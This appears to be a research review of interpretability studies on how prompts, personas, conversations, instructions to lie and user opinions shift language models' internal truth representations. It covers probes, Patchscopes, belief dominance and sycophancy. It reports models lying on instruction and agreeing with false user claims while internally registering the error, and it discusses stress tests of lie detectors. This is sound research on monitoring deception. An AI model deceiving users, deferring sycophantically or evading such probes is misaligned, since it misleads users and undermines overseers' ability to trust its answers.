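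Probes also err by responding to irrelevant text. When Schouten and colleagues replaced the letters of the science premises with random characters, the scores moved 1.04 times as much, on average, as with the real premises. Premises unrelated to the question moved them 0.90 times as much. For a probe trained with premises present, these figures fell to 0.52 and 0.58. So a shift in a probe's score after text is added is weak evidence that the model has used the text's content. The direction of the shift is more informative, since real premises generally moved the scores in the right direction and the probe was 93% accurate.

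It is less clear what a model should do when the prompt labels a premise incorrect but the model has reason to think it is true. The model could accept the label or rely on its own knowledge. Schouten and colleagues measure how far a model departs from each policy, and no model can follow both perfectly. In the later layers, the instruction-tuned OLMo depended more than the base version on whether the premise was labeled correct. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own assessment.

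Their best evidence that content matters comes from an intervention that leaves the prompt unchanged, so a change of format can't explain the result. In Llama 2 13B, they pushed the hidden states of premises labelled "correct" towards "false". The probabilities of answers those premises supported fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the probabilities of answers they contradicted rose. How the model represents the truth of one sentence therefore has some causal effect on how it represents the truth of a later one.

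### How far context turns a truth vector

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the effect of longer passages, such as fact-checks and film summaries, on four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, the prompt tells the model either to support it or to refute it. One of the two replies is true. The *truth vector* is the difference between the hidden states just before the true and false replies:

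$$v = h_{\text{true}} - h_{\text{false}}$$

They computed this vector with the passage ($v_c$) and without it ($v_n$), then compared the two by their angle and relative magnitude:

$$\theta = \arccos\frac{v_c \cdot v_n}{\|v_c\|\,\|v_n\|} \qquad\qquad m = \frac{\|v_c\|^2}{\|v_n\|^2}$$

An angle of 0° means that the passage left the direction unchanged, 90° means that the two vectors are perpendicular, and 180° means that they point in opposite directions, with true and false swapped. A relative magnitude above 1 means that the passage moved the two hidden states further apart.

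In the early layers, the vectors with and without the passage were roughly perpendicular. Truth probes are usually inaccurate in these layers, so the large angles may just mean that the models had not yet computed whether the statement was true. In the middle layers, the angle shrank considerably, reaching its minimum near layer 15 in the two larger models and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller ones. It then levelled off for most datasets and rose for some. The relative magnitude usually peaked in the middle layers and ended slightly above 1.

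One dataset pairs statements with passages that either agree with or contradict what a model is likely to have learned in training. The angle was consistently larger for contradicting passages, and in three of the four models it grew again in the later layers. To check that this was not just an effect of extra text, Adarsh and colleagues compared the passages with random text. The table gives the difference in angle between each kind of passage and random Wikipedia paragraphs of the same length, along with the relative magnitude, all from the final layer:

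| Model | Extra angle, contradicting | Extra angle, agreeing | Relative magnitude, contradicting | Relative magnitude, agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.1° | −7.0° | 1.20 | 1.34 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 16.2° | 4.9° | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.5° | −7.9° | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.9° | 1.7° | 1.26 | 1.16 |

In the two larger models, a contradicting passage turned the truth vector much further than irrelevant text did, so the passage's content must matter. Contradiction had the larger effect only on the vector's angle. In three of the four models, the relative magnitude was higher with agreeing passages than with contradicting ones.

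A change in the vector's direction does not necessarily mean that the model's belief has changed. For any one statement, the true and false replies also follow opposite instructions, so the vector includes the difference between being told to support a claim and being told to refute it. A passage could change how the model represents that difference without changing how it represents the fact. The angle and magnitude also had no consistent relationship with changes in the output probabilities of "True" and "False". Steering along the vectors reliably flipped the models' answers, but an encoding of the instruction might do that too.

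### Instructions to lie

A model instructed to lie is supposed to give the opposite answer, though the instruction is not evidence about whether the statement is true. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to label statements "True" or "False" after a neutral prompt, a prompt to be truthful and a prompt to be deceptive. On simple affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct label 97% of the time after the neutral prompt and 10% after the deceptive one. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell from 98% to 16%. Other models complied less. Accuracy fell only to 60% for Llama-3.1-70B and to 92% for Mistral-7B.

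Linear probes could predict the instructed answer from the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B after all three prompts. Accuracy peaked near layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Long and colleagues infer that the factual content survives and that later layers select the opposite word, although they say the probes can't prove this causally.

The probes suggest that the hidden states still distinguish true statements from false ones under the deceptive prompt, since the instructed answer is the correct one reversed. They don't show whether the encoding stays the same, because the researchers trained a new probe for each prompt, which can hide a swap or rotation in it. Applying the neutral prompt's probe to the deceptive prompt's hidden states would be a better test.

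They also used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break a hidden state down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. The deceptive prompt changed these features much more than the truthful prompt did, mostly in the early and middle layers. But the main measures compare averages over a whole dataset, true and false statements together, so they would register anything the prompt adds to every hidden state, such as a representation of the word "dishonest". They may therefore reflect the instruction to lie rather than a change in how the model represents any particular fact.

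### Personas and probes that follow instructions

A model can also give false answers because it is playing a character. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* describes a test of Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B with 15 personas whose views conflict with the facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Each model answered yes-or-no questions in a short sentence, once as the ordinary assistant and once in character.

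Here a probe could succeed by recognizing the persona's prompt, because every false answer follows such a prompt and every true one follows the assistant's. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the same persona prompt. A further test sets truth against obedience. The prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe must rank "(13)", which is right but in the wrong brackets, above "[11]", which is wrong but follows the format. These are the AUROCs of four probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

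| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Facts, plus orders to give the wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

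The first three probes gave higher truth scores to incorrect sums in the required brackets than to correct sums in other brackets. If such a probe's score drops after a new instruction, the reason may be only that the answer disobeys the instruction. The fourth probe avoids this problem because its training data includes cases where the system prompt requires a false answer. It still separated true from false almost perfectly when the model adopted a persona, which suggests that the model keeps the distinction while playing a character who denies it.

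*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about historical characters such as Darwin. It compares falsehoods that people of the period believed with falsehoods on the same topics that they would have rejected. A persona prompt made Llama 3.3 70B adopt the character's identity in every test response, but it barely changed the probe's truth scores for the period's beliefs. Scores fell for both kinds of falsehood, but less for those the character would have believed. The persona therefore had a small effect specific to the character's beliefs, but it did not lead the probe to score the false claims as true.

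The probe could detect larger changes. Sturgeon and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model on bad medical advice, which can make a model behave badly in many other areas. Falsehoods that denied or endorsed historical atrocities then moved 28% of the way from the average score for false statements to the average for true ones. Fine-tuning on examples of a historical character's speech moved beliefs from that character's period by only 5%. One limitation is that the statements appeared in the user's turn, so most of the scores concern claims the model read rather than claims it made.

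### Scores that invert over a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much larger changes. They gave Gemma 3 27B pre-written conversations as though it had taken part in them, then appended yes-or-no questions with each possible answer. A probe read the hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No". Their *factuality margin* is

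$$M = \sum_i \bigl[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\bigr]$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, $a_i^+$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^-$ is the other answer. If the factual answer to a single question scores 2 and the other scores −1, the margin is 3. If the scores become −1 and 1, the margin is −2, and the probe now ranks the false answer as more factual. A shift common to both scores cancels out, so it can't make the margin negative.

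Lampinen and colleagues first tested a prompt declaring "opposite day", followed by two examples of reversed answers. After this prompt, the margin of a probe trained without any earlier text became negative. Such a probe might detect which answer the model is supposed to give rather than which is true. They therefore trained a new probe on questions asked both normally and after the opposite-day prompt, always labelling the factual answer as factual. The new probe had to find a direction that identified the factual answer whether or not the prompt reversed the answers.

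They then used the new probe on two conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which it comes to make extravagant spiritual claims. In both, the margin for questions on the topic became negative, while the margin for general facts stayed roughly the same. The model's own accuracy followed a similar pattern:

| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | After the conversation on consciousness | After the spiritual conversation |
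|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | Not reported |
| Spiritual claims | 77.8% | Not reported | Not reported | 0% |

The researchers count denials of consciousness as factual, which is disputable, but the spiritual conversation produced the same pattern on less ambiguous questions. A conversation that Gemma itself took part in had a similar effect to the replayed ones. The 12-billion-parameter version changed in the same way but somewhat less, and the 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed.

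Framing made a large difference. A science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun had very little effect on questions about its subject, and a story about a language model becoming conscious had only a modest one, so a long passage containing false claims is not enough to invert the margin. The effect was much stronger when the model appeared to have made the claims itself.

In another test, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the margin swung depending on which side Gemma was playing. A lasting change of belief would not reverse each time the speaker changed, so Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation. In the spiritual conversation, adding a turn in which the model criticized its earlier replies moved the margin much of the way back, but not above zero.

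Steering can also have different effects at different points in a conversation. The researchers found a direction that made the model more likely to answer "yes" when there was no earlier text. Steering in the same direction made "no" more likely after the spiritual conversation, but still made "yes" more likely after the conversation on consciousness. The experiment does not test whether the inverted scores cause the model's false answers, because the researchers took this direction from the token before the answer, whereas the margin comes from the answer itself.

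### Why two similar controls gave different results

Lampinen and colleagues trained their probe on reversed answers, and its scores still inverted. The best probe in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* was also trained on prompts that demanded wrong answers, but it kept an AUROC of at least 0.900 when the model was given personas. The difference in results can't be due to the model, because both studies tested Gemma 3 27B.

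The results may differ because the studies use different kinds of role-play. A persona prompt assigns a character in a single instruction, while the conversations contain several turns in which the model appears to commit to a claim. Where each probe reads the hidden state may also matter, since one reads it at a bare "Yes" or "No" and the other at the end of a full sentence. After a conversation, the hidden state at "Yes" could reflect whether the word fits the model's earlier replies. Training the probe on opposite-day prompts would not remove that influence, because those prompts reverse every answer, not just those on one topic. Applying the more robust persona probe to the conversations would test these explanations, but neither study does so.

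### General and local truth directions

The truthfulness spectrum hypothesis could reconcile such findings. Ying and colleagues propose that a model's truth directions range from general ones that work across many subjects and situations to local ones that work in only one. A probe trained on a single kind of statement picks up a mixture of these directions, so it may fail in a new setting even if a general direction exists.

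The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. The same probes were close to chance, with AUROCs of about 0.55, when the model lied to agree with a user or was prompted to pretend to be dishonest. But a single probe trained on all the datasets worked well on each of them.

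Ying and colleagues also separated the two kinds of direction. They trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the hidden states and repeated this several times. After removing these general directions, they still found others that were accurate for one kind of truth and near chance for the rest.

This makes a failed transfer test weaker evidence that the model has no shared encoding of truth, but it doesn't show that the model uses a general direction. In experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, steering along local directions raised the odds of a correct answer against a wrong one by about 5% on average, while steering along the general direction lowered them by about 7%. The researchers suggest that a general direction may combine several local ones, and may be useful for detecting falsehoods without being part of how the model produces its answers.

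The hypothesis also fits almost any pattern of results, because researchers can call a probe's direction general if the probe transfers and local if it fails. The weighted cosine makes the hypothesis more precise, but researchers must train a second probe in the new setting before they can compute it. A probe trained on two settings may still fail in a third, as the conversations that inverted Gemma's scores suggest.

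### Content, format or role

The evidence that a prompt changes what a model represents as true is strongest where the effect depends on the text's meaning. Pushing a model's internal representation of a premise towards "false" changed the scores of related answers, even though the wording stayed the same. In larger models, contradicting passages turned the truth vectors further than random text of the same length did. Both results involve relevant claims, which should influence a model's assessment, and neither result shows that the model abandoned what it knew.

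Adding "Answer:" is better described as a change of format, because it adds a new position with its own truth direction and leaves the statement's encoding intact. Scrambled premises and square brackets also change probe scores for reasons unrelated to truth. In the conversations, the model's role is the most likely explanation for the inversion. The inversion is specific to the topic, as a changed belief would be, but it depends on which side the model is playing. This temporary change might still count as a changed belief if a belief is defined only as a state that guides behaviour, and if the inverted representation turned out to cause the answers.

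These eight studies changed requests, premises, passages, personas and whole conversations, but none varied confidence wording alone. The closest case is the switch from "correct" to "incorrect" in the premises, which also changes what the prompt asserts. The same set-up could test the effect of confidence wording directly by labelling a premise "possibly correct", "correct" or "definitely correct" and measuring the score of the statement that follows. Using the same three labels on scrambled and unrelated premises would show how much of any change comes from the extra word itself.

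## Following two competing answers through the hidden states

A truth probe scores one statement at a time, so it doesn't show how two answers compete while a model decides between them. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues followed such pairs of answers in Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Qwen3-4B. They did this to test a proposed indicator of consciousness, which requires a system to have beliefs that guide its actions and to monitor those beliefs. They stress that meeting it would not prove a model conscious. In one prompt, they tell the model that its memory is unreliable but suggest no other answer, so the prompt is close to a pure confidence cue.

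Most of the questions come from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each fact with a false alternative, such as New York instead of Paris as the capital of France. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the prompt contained no false claim. Each model reasons in its own words, Gemma for about 70 tokens and Llama for about 100, then writes "Final answer:" and its choice.

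### Decoding a hidden state into text

To find out which answer a hidden state encodes, the researchers get the model to describe it. They use a method that Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Patchscopes*:

1. The model reads the question and writes its reasoning, and software saves the hidden state at one position and layer.
2. The same model starts a separate run on a new prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x".
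3. When this run reaches a chosen layer, software replaces the hidden state at "x" with the saved one.
4. The run continues and the model generates text. If the text contains "Paris", the saved hidden state counts as encoding Paris.

The second prompt never mentions France, so any information about the original question must come from the saved vector. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the method to trace how a model processes a name across its layers. At the last token of "Alexander the Great", the descriptions changed from Great Britain in an early layer to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander.

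They also note that the layers after the insertion can add information, so the method shows what a model can recover from a hidden state, which may be more than the state contains. For example, a vector that encodes only "France" might lead the second run to write that the capital is Paris.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this problem in 8-billion-parameter models. They taught one model facts about invented people, then had it describe hidden states from another model that had never learned those facts. With Patchscopes, the descriptions still contained the right fact in 24% to 50% of cases, depending on the kind of fact. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, but others probably came from the describing model's own knowledge.

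### The belief dominance score

For an answer $b$ and the hidden state $h_i^{\ell}$ at position $i$ and layer $\ell$, the researchers insert the hidden state at several layers of the second run and collect the resulting texts. They set $\psi(h_i^{\ell}, b)$ to 1 if any of these texts names the answer and to 0 if none does. *Belief dominance* is the average:

$$\text{BD}(b) = \frac{1}{N L}\sum_i \sum_{\ell} \psi(h_i^{\ell}, b)$$

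where $N$ is the number of positions in the reasoning and $L$ is the number of layers. The difference score compares the correct answer with the false one:

$$\text{BDDiff} = \text{BD}(b_{\text{correct}}) - \text{BD}(b_{\text{false}})$$

It ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when the correct answer dominates. In the main results, it covers only a quarter of the layers (46 to 60 in Gemma and 54 to 73 in Llama), where the signal was clearest on a separate set of examples. It also excludes positions where neither answer could be decoded from any layer.

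Suppose a model writes ten tokens of reasoning and the researchers examine four layers. At six of the tokens they can decode neither city, which leaves four tokens and 16 hidden states. If "Paris" appears in the descriptions of 12 of these and "New York" in 4, the two dominance scores are 0.75 and 0.25, and the difference is 0.50. The two scores need not add up to 1, because one hidden state can count for both answers or for neither. If the researchers kept all ten tokens, the difference would be 12/40 − 4/40, or 0.20.

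### Doubt, neutral mention and assertion

These are the median difference scores for 300 questions per prompt:

| Addition to the question | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Doubt ("Your internal memory for factual details is known to be unreliable") | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Neutral mention ("New York is a city") | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Assertion ("The capital of France is New York") | −0.35 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
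| The same claim from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| The same claim from *Encyclopedia Britannica* | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Assertion, with an instruction to trust its own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Assertion, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The assertion lowered the score much more than the neutral mention did, so the score depends on what the prompt claims, not just on which words it contains. Gemma's score became negative, while the correct answer stayed ahead in Llama and Qwen.

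The source of the claim also affected the scores, as it affects models' answers. In all three models, the score after an unsourced claim was closer to the score for *Britannica* than to the score for Reddit, so naming a poor source weakened the claim more than naming a good one strengthened it. An unsourced claim may already count as fairly reliable.

The doubt cue lowered the median score by only 0.03 to 0.05, although it includes the claim that the model's first answer to a factual question is "more likely to be wrong than right". To be consistent with this claim, the model would have to give its first answer less than a 50% chance of being right. Mentioning New York as a city, which is no evidence about the capital of France, lowered the median by 0.11 to 0.16.

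The effect of the neutral mention may come from simple repetition. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that any word in the prompt becomes more probable in the output, even one chosen at random. In GPT-2 and in Llama models of up to 13 billion parameters, such words often became 10 to 100 times more probable, though usually from a very low starting point. The word "Asia" on its own made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to place Greece in Asia. False statements had a larger effect than true ones. When Niu and colleagues switched off a set of attention heads, between 3% and 10% of the total, the model's output became much like its output without the extra text.

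### How firm the comparison is

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested pairs of prompts for significance by comparing scores question by question. The doubt cue differs significantly from no cue in both larger models (p = 0.0003 in Gemma and 0.00001 in Llama). So do the neutral mention and the assertion, the two sources, and the two instructions. But the tests do not compare doubt with neutral mention. That comparison rests on the medians alone, and it depends on how the researchers compute the score. The table shows how far each cue lowered the median:

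| Scoring method | Gemma, doubt | Gemma, mention | Llama, doubt | Llama, mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| All layers | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| All positions | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The two cues have almost the same effect when all layers are included. When all positions are included, the order reverses and doubt has the larger effect.

The reversal may occur because the doubt cue seems to make the models write more text that encodes neither answer, perhaps about their unreliable memory. For any one piece of reasoning, the score over all positions equals the main score multiplied by the share of positions where at least one answer can be decoded. Dividing the median score over all positions by the median main score therefore roughly estimates this share. In Gemma it is about 22% with no cue, 21% after the neutral mention and 10% after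 the doubt cue. In Llama it is about 25%, 24% and 13%. Where an answer can be decoded, the correct one dominates almost as much as without the cue. The estimate is rough because a ratio of medians can differ from the typical ratio, and the study does not report the shares themselves.

The doubt cue may therefore change what the model writes about more than it changes the balance between the two answers. This is not enough to conclude that confidence wording generally has less effect than mentioning a rival answer.

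### From the score to the final answer

The score is usually positive before the correct answer and negative before the false one, and its sign predicted the final answer in 90% of cases. Counting how often each answer appears in the written reasoning predicted the final answer in 72.8% of cases. The *logit lens*, which applies the unembedding matrix to hidden states from earlier layers, predicted it in 73.6%.

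The score also correlates with the logits of the two answers just before the model gives its choice. In Llama, the correlation is 0.73 for the correct answer's logit and −0.71 for the false answer's. The correlations are weaker in Gemma, at 0.44 and −0.36.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered the models towards the answer they had not chosen. They took a hidden state that encoded this answer, from a position where no layer encoded the chosen one. They restarted the reasoning from there and added the vector at every tenth token. An attempt succeeded if it moved the difference between the two answers' logits in the intended direction, which would happen by chance half the time. Success rates ranged from 66.7% to 85.4% across Gemma and Llama, both directions of steering and two tasks. (The second task asks which noun a pronoun refers to, such as whether "it" means the bee or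 the flower.)

A shift in logits does not always change the answer. Slightly stronger steering flipped the final answer in 28% of cases. Random noise flipped it in 4.6% and an unrelated hidden state in 6.5%, so the effect depends on the vector's content. When the researchers forced the model to reproduce its original reasoning word for word, steering still flipped 19% of answers, which means changes to the reasoning text can't be the only cause.

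The encoded answer therefore influences the reply. This doesn't show that the model represents the answer as true, because adding a "New York" vector could make the words "New York" more probable in much the same way as mentioning them in the prompt.

### A decodable answer is not an accepted one

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues acknowledge that decoding shows only that a hidden state encodes a concept, not that the model endorses it. This matters because the score covers reasoning in which the model may discuss both answers. If the model writes that the user named New York but the capital is Paris, the hidden states around "New York" will probably decode to New York, even though the sentence gives Paris as the answer.

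The researchers argue that averaging over the whole reasoning limits the influence of such passing mentions. This works for a single mention in a long text, but less well when the model spends several sentences explaining why a claim is false. In 64% of the cases where the model answered correctly despite the prompt, the false answer was strongly encoded during the reasoning but did not show up in the final logits. The researchers present this as information missing from the logits, but we would also expect it if the model considered the false answer and rejected it.

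A better test of the cues would keep the reasoning text fixed, as forced decoding does for answers, and change only the prompt. Any difference in the scores would then come from how the model processes the text, not from what it writes. The researchers used fixed text for steering but not for comparing the cues.

### Whether models can report their own scores

A model that had access to its own belief dominance could use it when reporting confidence. To test for such access, the researchers adapted a method from *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025). That study gave models example sentences with labels computed from the models' own hidden states, then asked them to label new sentences.

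Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues sorted the dominance scores into low, medium and high. They gave the model 30 labelled questions, described the label only as the activation of its "brain", and asked it to label others. Guessing would be right 33% of the time:

| Model | Dominance of the correct answer | Dominance of the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 48% | 42% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% | 54% |
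| Qwen3-4B | 44% | 48% |

Patterns in the text, such as a link between *Britannica* and a high score for the false answer, are not the main reason a model can do this well. Accuracy fell only from 47% to 45% when the example questions used different kinds of cue from the test questions.

Each model also predicted its own scores better than the other's in the 356 cases where the two disagreed. But in all of these cases Gemma's score was high and Llama's was low, so the result could also arise if Gemma simply tends to give higher labels than Llama.

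An intervention provides stronger evidence that the reports depend on what the hidden states contain. Adding a hidden state that encoded the false answer, without changing the text, raised the share of "high" labels for that answer from 17% to 47% in Gemma and from 7% to 24% in Llama. Adding an unrelated hidden state had much less effect. The researchers accept that ordinary processing could produce this result, since a model whose hidden states contain more of "New York" may give that answer a higher label without a separate process that monitors those states.

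In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) asked four models to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score computed from their hidden states. Neither the sentence nor the instructions revealed what the score measured. The models' control over their hidden states was small and inconsistent across models and datasets. Aoki and colleagues conclude that the control found by Li, Xiong and colleagues may have relied on clues in the text. Their experiment does not test whether models can report their internal states.

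### Belief as whatever guides the answer

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues defend their action-guiding definition of belief on practical grounds. Researchers who define a belief as what a model holds to be true must separate the model's view of the truth from the truth itself, which is difficult when their labels come from the facts. Defining beliefs by their role in behaviour avoids this problem. To the objection that this makes their main finding true by definition, they reply that a representation can guide the next few words without consistently affecting the final answer, so they still had to test for that effect.

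*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses a similar notion of belief. It treats activation steering and examples in the prompt as two ways of changing a single belief state. Its mathematical model, fitted on some steering strengths, predicts how Llama-3.1-8B responds to others.

This definition is a problem for research on wording because following an instruction can count as a change of belief. Gemma's lowest score came when the prompt told it to treat the user as authoritative "regardless of any internal knowledge", and it then always gave the user's answer. The difference score can't show whether the instruction changed what Gemma represented as true or only the answer it gave.

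## Whether agreeing with a user's false claim changes what the model represents

*Sycophancy* is a model's deference to a user's stated view, even when that view is wrong. For example, a model might answer "Paris" when a user asks for the capital of France, but "London" when the user adds "I believe it's London". Researchers have proposed two explanations. In the *override* explanation, the model still represents Paris as correct but agrees with the user anyway. In the *updating* explanation, the model treats the user's claim as evidence and gives it too much weight.

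Both accounts predict the answer "London". They also predict the same hidden states for the question, because a claim added afterwards can't change them. We don't yet know how much of the information about Paris reaches the end of the prompt, where the model computes its answer.

### Where the preference changes

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with about 7 billion parameters each on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They added an opinion before each question, such as "I believe the right answer is B", that always named a randomly chosen wrong option. On average, the models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. These rates include questions a model would have got wrong without the opinion, so they overstate how often the opinion changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

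To find out when the preference changes, they applied the logit lens at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their *decision score* for an option is

$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\min}}{l_{\max} - l_{\min}}$$

where $l_x$ is the option's logit, and $l_{\min}$ and $l_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest logits among the four options. The favourite therefore scores 1 and the least likely option scores 0. In Llama, no option stood out in the first ten layers. The scores separated between layers 16 and 19, and from about layer 19 the user's answer led. The turn in Qwen came near layer 22.

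When the prompt included the opinion, the correct answer never gained the clear lead in the scores that it gained without the opinion. The scores therefore don't support the word "overridden", which suggests that the model first settles on the right answer and then abandons it. The scores also don't measure how strong a preference is, since logits of 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7 give the same four scores as logits of 20, 19, 18 and 17. And the logit lens detects only information that is already in the form of an answer, so a model could represent the right answer in some other form without affecting the scores.

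Wang and colleagues then swapped hidden states between runs with and without the opinion. Inserting the state from the run without the opinion lowered Llama's agreement rate by 36%, and the reverse swap raised it to 47%. They swapped at the layer where the two runs' output distributions differed most, which was layer 32 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 27 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. A swap that late replaces an almost finished answer, so it would change the output wherever in the network the preference had arisen.

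### Claimed expertise and grammatical person

If models treat a user's claim as evidence, they should agree with an expert more often than with a beginner. Wang and colleagues had the user claim to be one or the other ("As a Novice in High-school Statistics...") and found almost no effect. They reported a variation of at most 4.4 percentage points for any model, although their full results show a gap of 7.2 points for Pythia. When they rewrote the opinion in the third person, so that it was someone else's, agreement fell in all seven models, by an average of 13.6 points according to their summary and slightly more according to the full results.

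They conclude that models respond to the presence of an opinion and ignore authority. The results for their four instruction-tuned models suggest otherwise:

| Model | "I", beginner | "I", expert | "They", beginner | "They", expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7% | 45.8% | 23.9% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.0% | 39.5% | 23.5% | 34.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.6% | 61.9% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| OLMoE | 77.9% | 77.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |

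Agreement stayed the same or fell slightly when the user claimed expertise, but it was 6 to 11 points higher when a third person was an expert rather than a beginner. The other three models showed no consistent pattern.

Any user can claim to be an expert, so a model has some reason to treat the two cases differently. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) makes this point in reply to Wang and colleagues. It also objects that their descriptions of expertise signal skill but not institutional standing, and argues that agreement does increase with authority when, for example, a board-certified physician gives an opinion on a medical question.

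*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) found that when users disputed an answer, their own claims of expertise made Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen2.5 32B more likely to yield in general. In GPT-5.4, these claims increased only the yielding that depended on the model's own uncertainty, and in Olmo 3.1 32B they increased both kinds of yielding. The updating account predicts that a model will yield more readily when it is unsure.

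### A signal that the user is wrong

The most direct evidence for override comes from *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026), which studies twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. One prompt states a right or wrong answer to a trivia question as the user's belief and ends with "Am I correct?" Another asks whether a statement containing the answer is true or false. For each prompt, Pandey measured how much each attention head's output differed between right and wrong answers, then listed the heads with the largest differences.

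In Gemma-2-2B, the two lists shared 13 of their top 15 heads, when about one would be expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. In the true-or-false task, which Pandey calls "factual lying", the model only has to judge whether a statement is true. In a separate test, seven models were explicitly instructed to lie, and 25% to 74% of the top heads for that task were also on the sycophancy list.

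Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, object that comparing right with wrong opinions finds attention heads that track truth rather than heads that carry the user's opinion. Those heads are therefore a poor explanation of why models agree, but the objection does not weaken the case that models register the error, which is the part of the override account that matters here.

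Further support comes from a probe that Pandey trained to tell wrong user opinions from right ones and then applied to isolated statements. Its AUROC was 0.83 for Gemma-2-2B, 0.84 for Mistral-7B and 0.85 for Qwen3-8B, but only 0.61 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The result for Qwen3-8B is the most informative. That model agreed with every wrong opinion in a held-out test, yet its hidden states still separated wrong opinions from right ones, in a way that carried over to plain false statements.

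Ying and colleagues found that truth probes performed close to chance when a model agreed with a user's error. Pandey's explanation is that a full classifier also learns features specific to its training task, while a simple difference of averages captures only what the tasks share. But the probe that transferred in Pandey's study was also a full classifier. The two results may not conflict, because Ying and colleagues trained on plain truths and tested on agreement, while Pandey did the reverse.

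Some of the signal is unrelated to truth. Pandey listed the 100 sparse-autoencoder features in Llama-3.1-8B that changed most for wrong opinions. Of these, 41 were also on the list for false statements, and 24 were on the list for positive and negative film reviews.

### Removing the signal

If these heads help a model resist false claims, switching them off should make it agree more. In Gemma-2-2B, setting the 13 shared heads to zero raised agreement with wrong opinions from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on the true-or-false task went from 69% to 70%. Pandey also removed the direction that separates wrong opinions from right ones, which raised agreement from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma-2-27B and by 27 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B.

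Pandey concludes that the heads control deference, not knowledge. However, removing heads that detect false statements should make a model worse at judging whether statements are true, and Gemma judged them just as well without these heads. Other parts of the network may do the same job. Alternatively, the heads may help to produce a "no". The direction in Gemma suggests this, since one end favours words such as "none" and "neither" and the other favours "yes" and "agreed". If removing the heads only made Gemma more likely to say "yes", it would also agree with more wrong opinions without losing any knowledge.

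Zeroing Qwen3-8B's shared heads lowered agreement by 61 points instead of raising it. Its accuracy on the true-or-false task was 50% before and after, no better than guessing, so the lack of change is not evidence about what the model knows.

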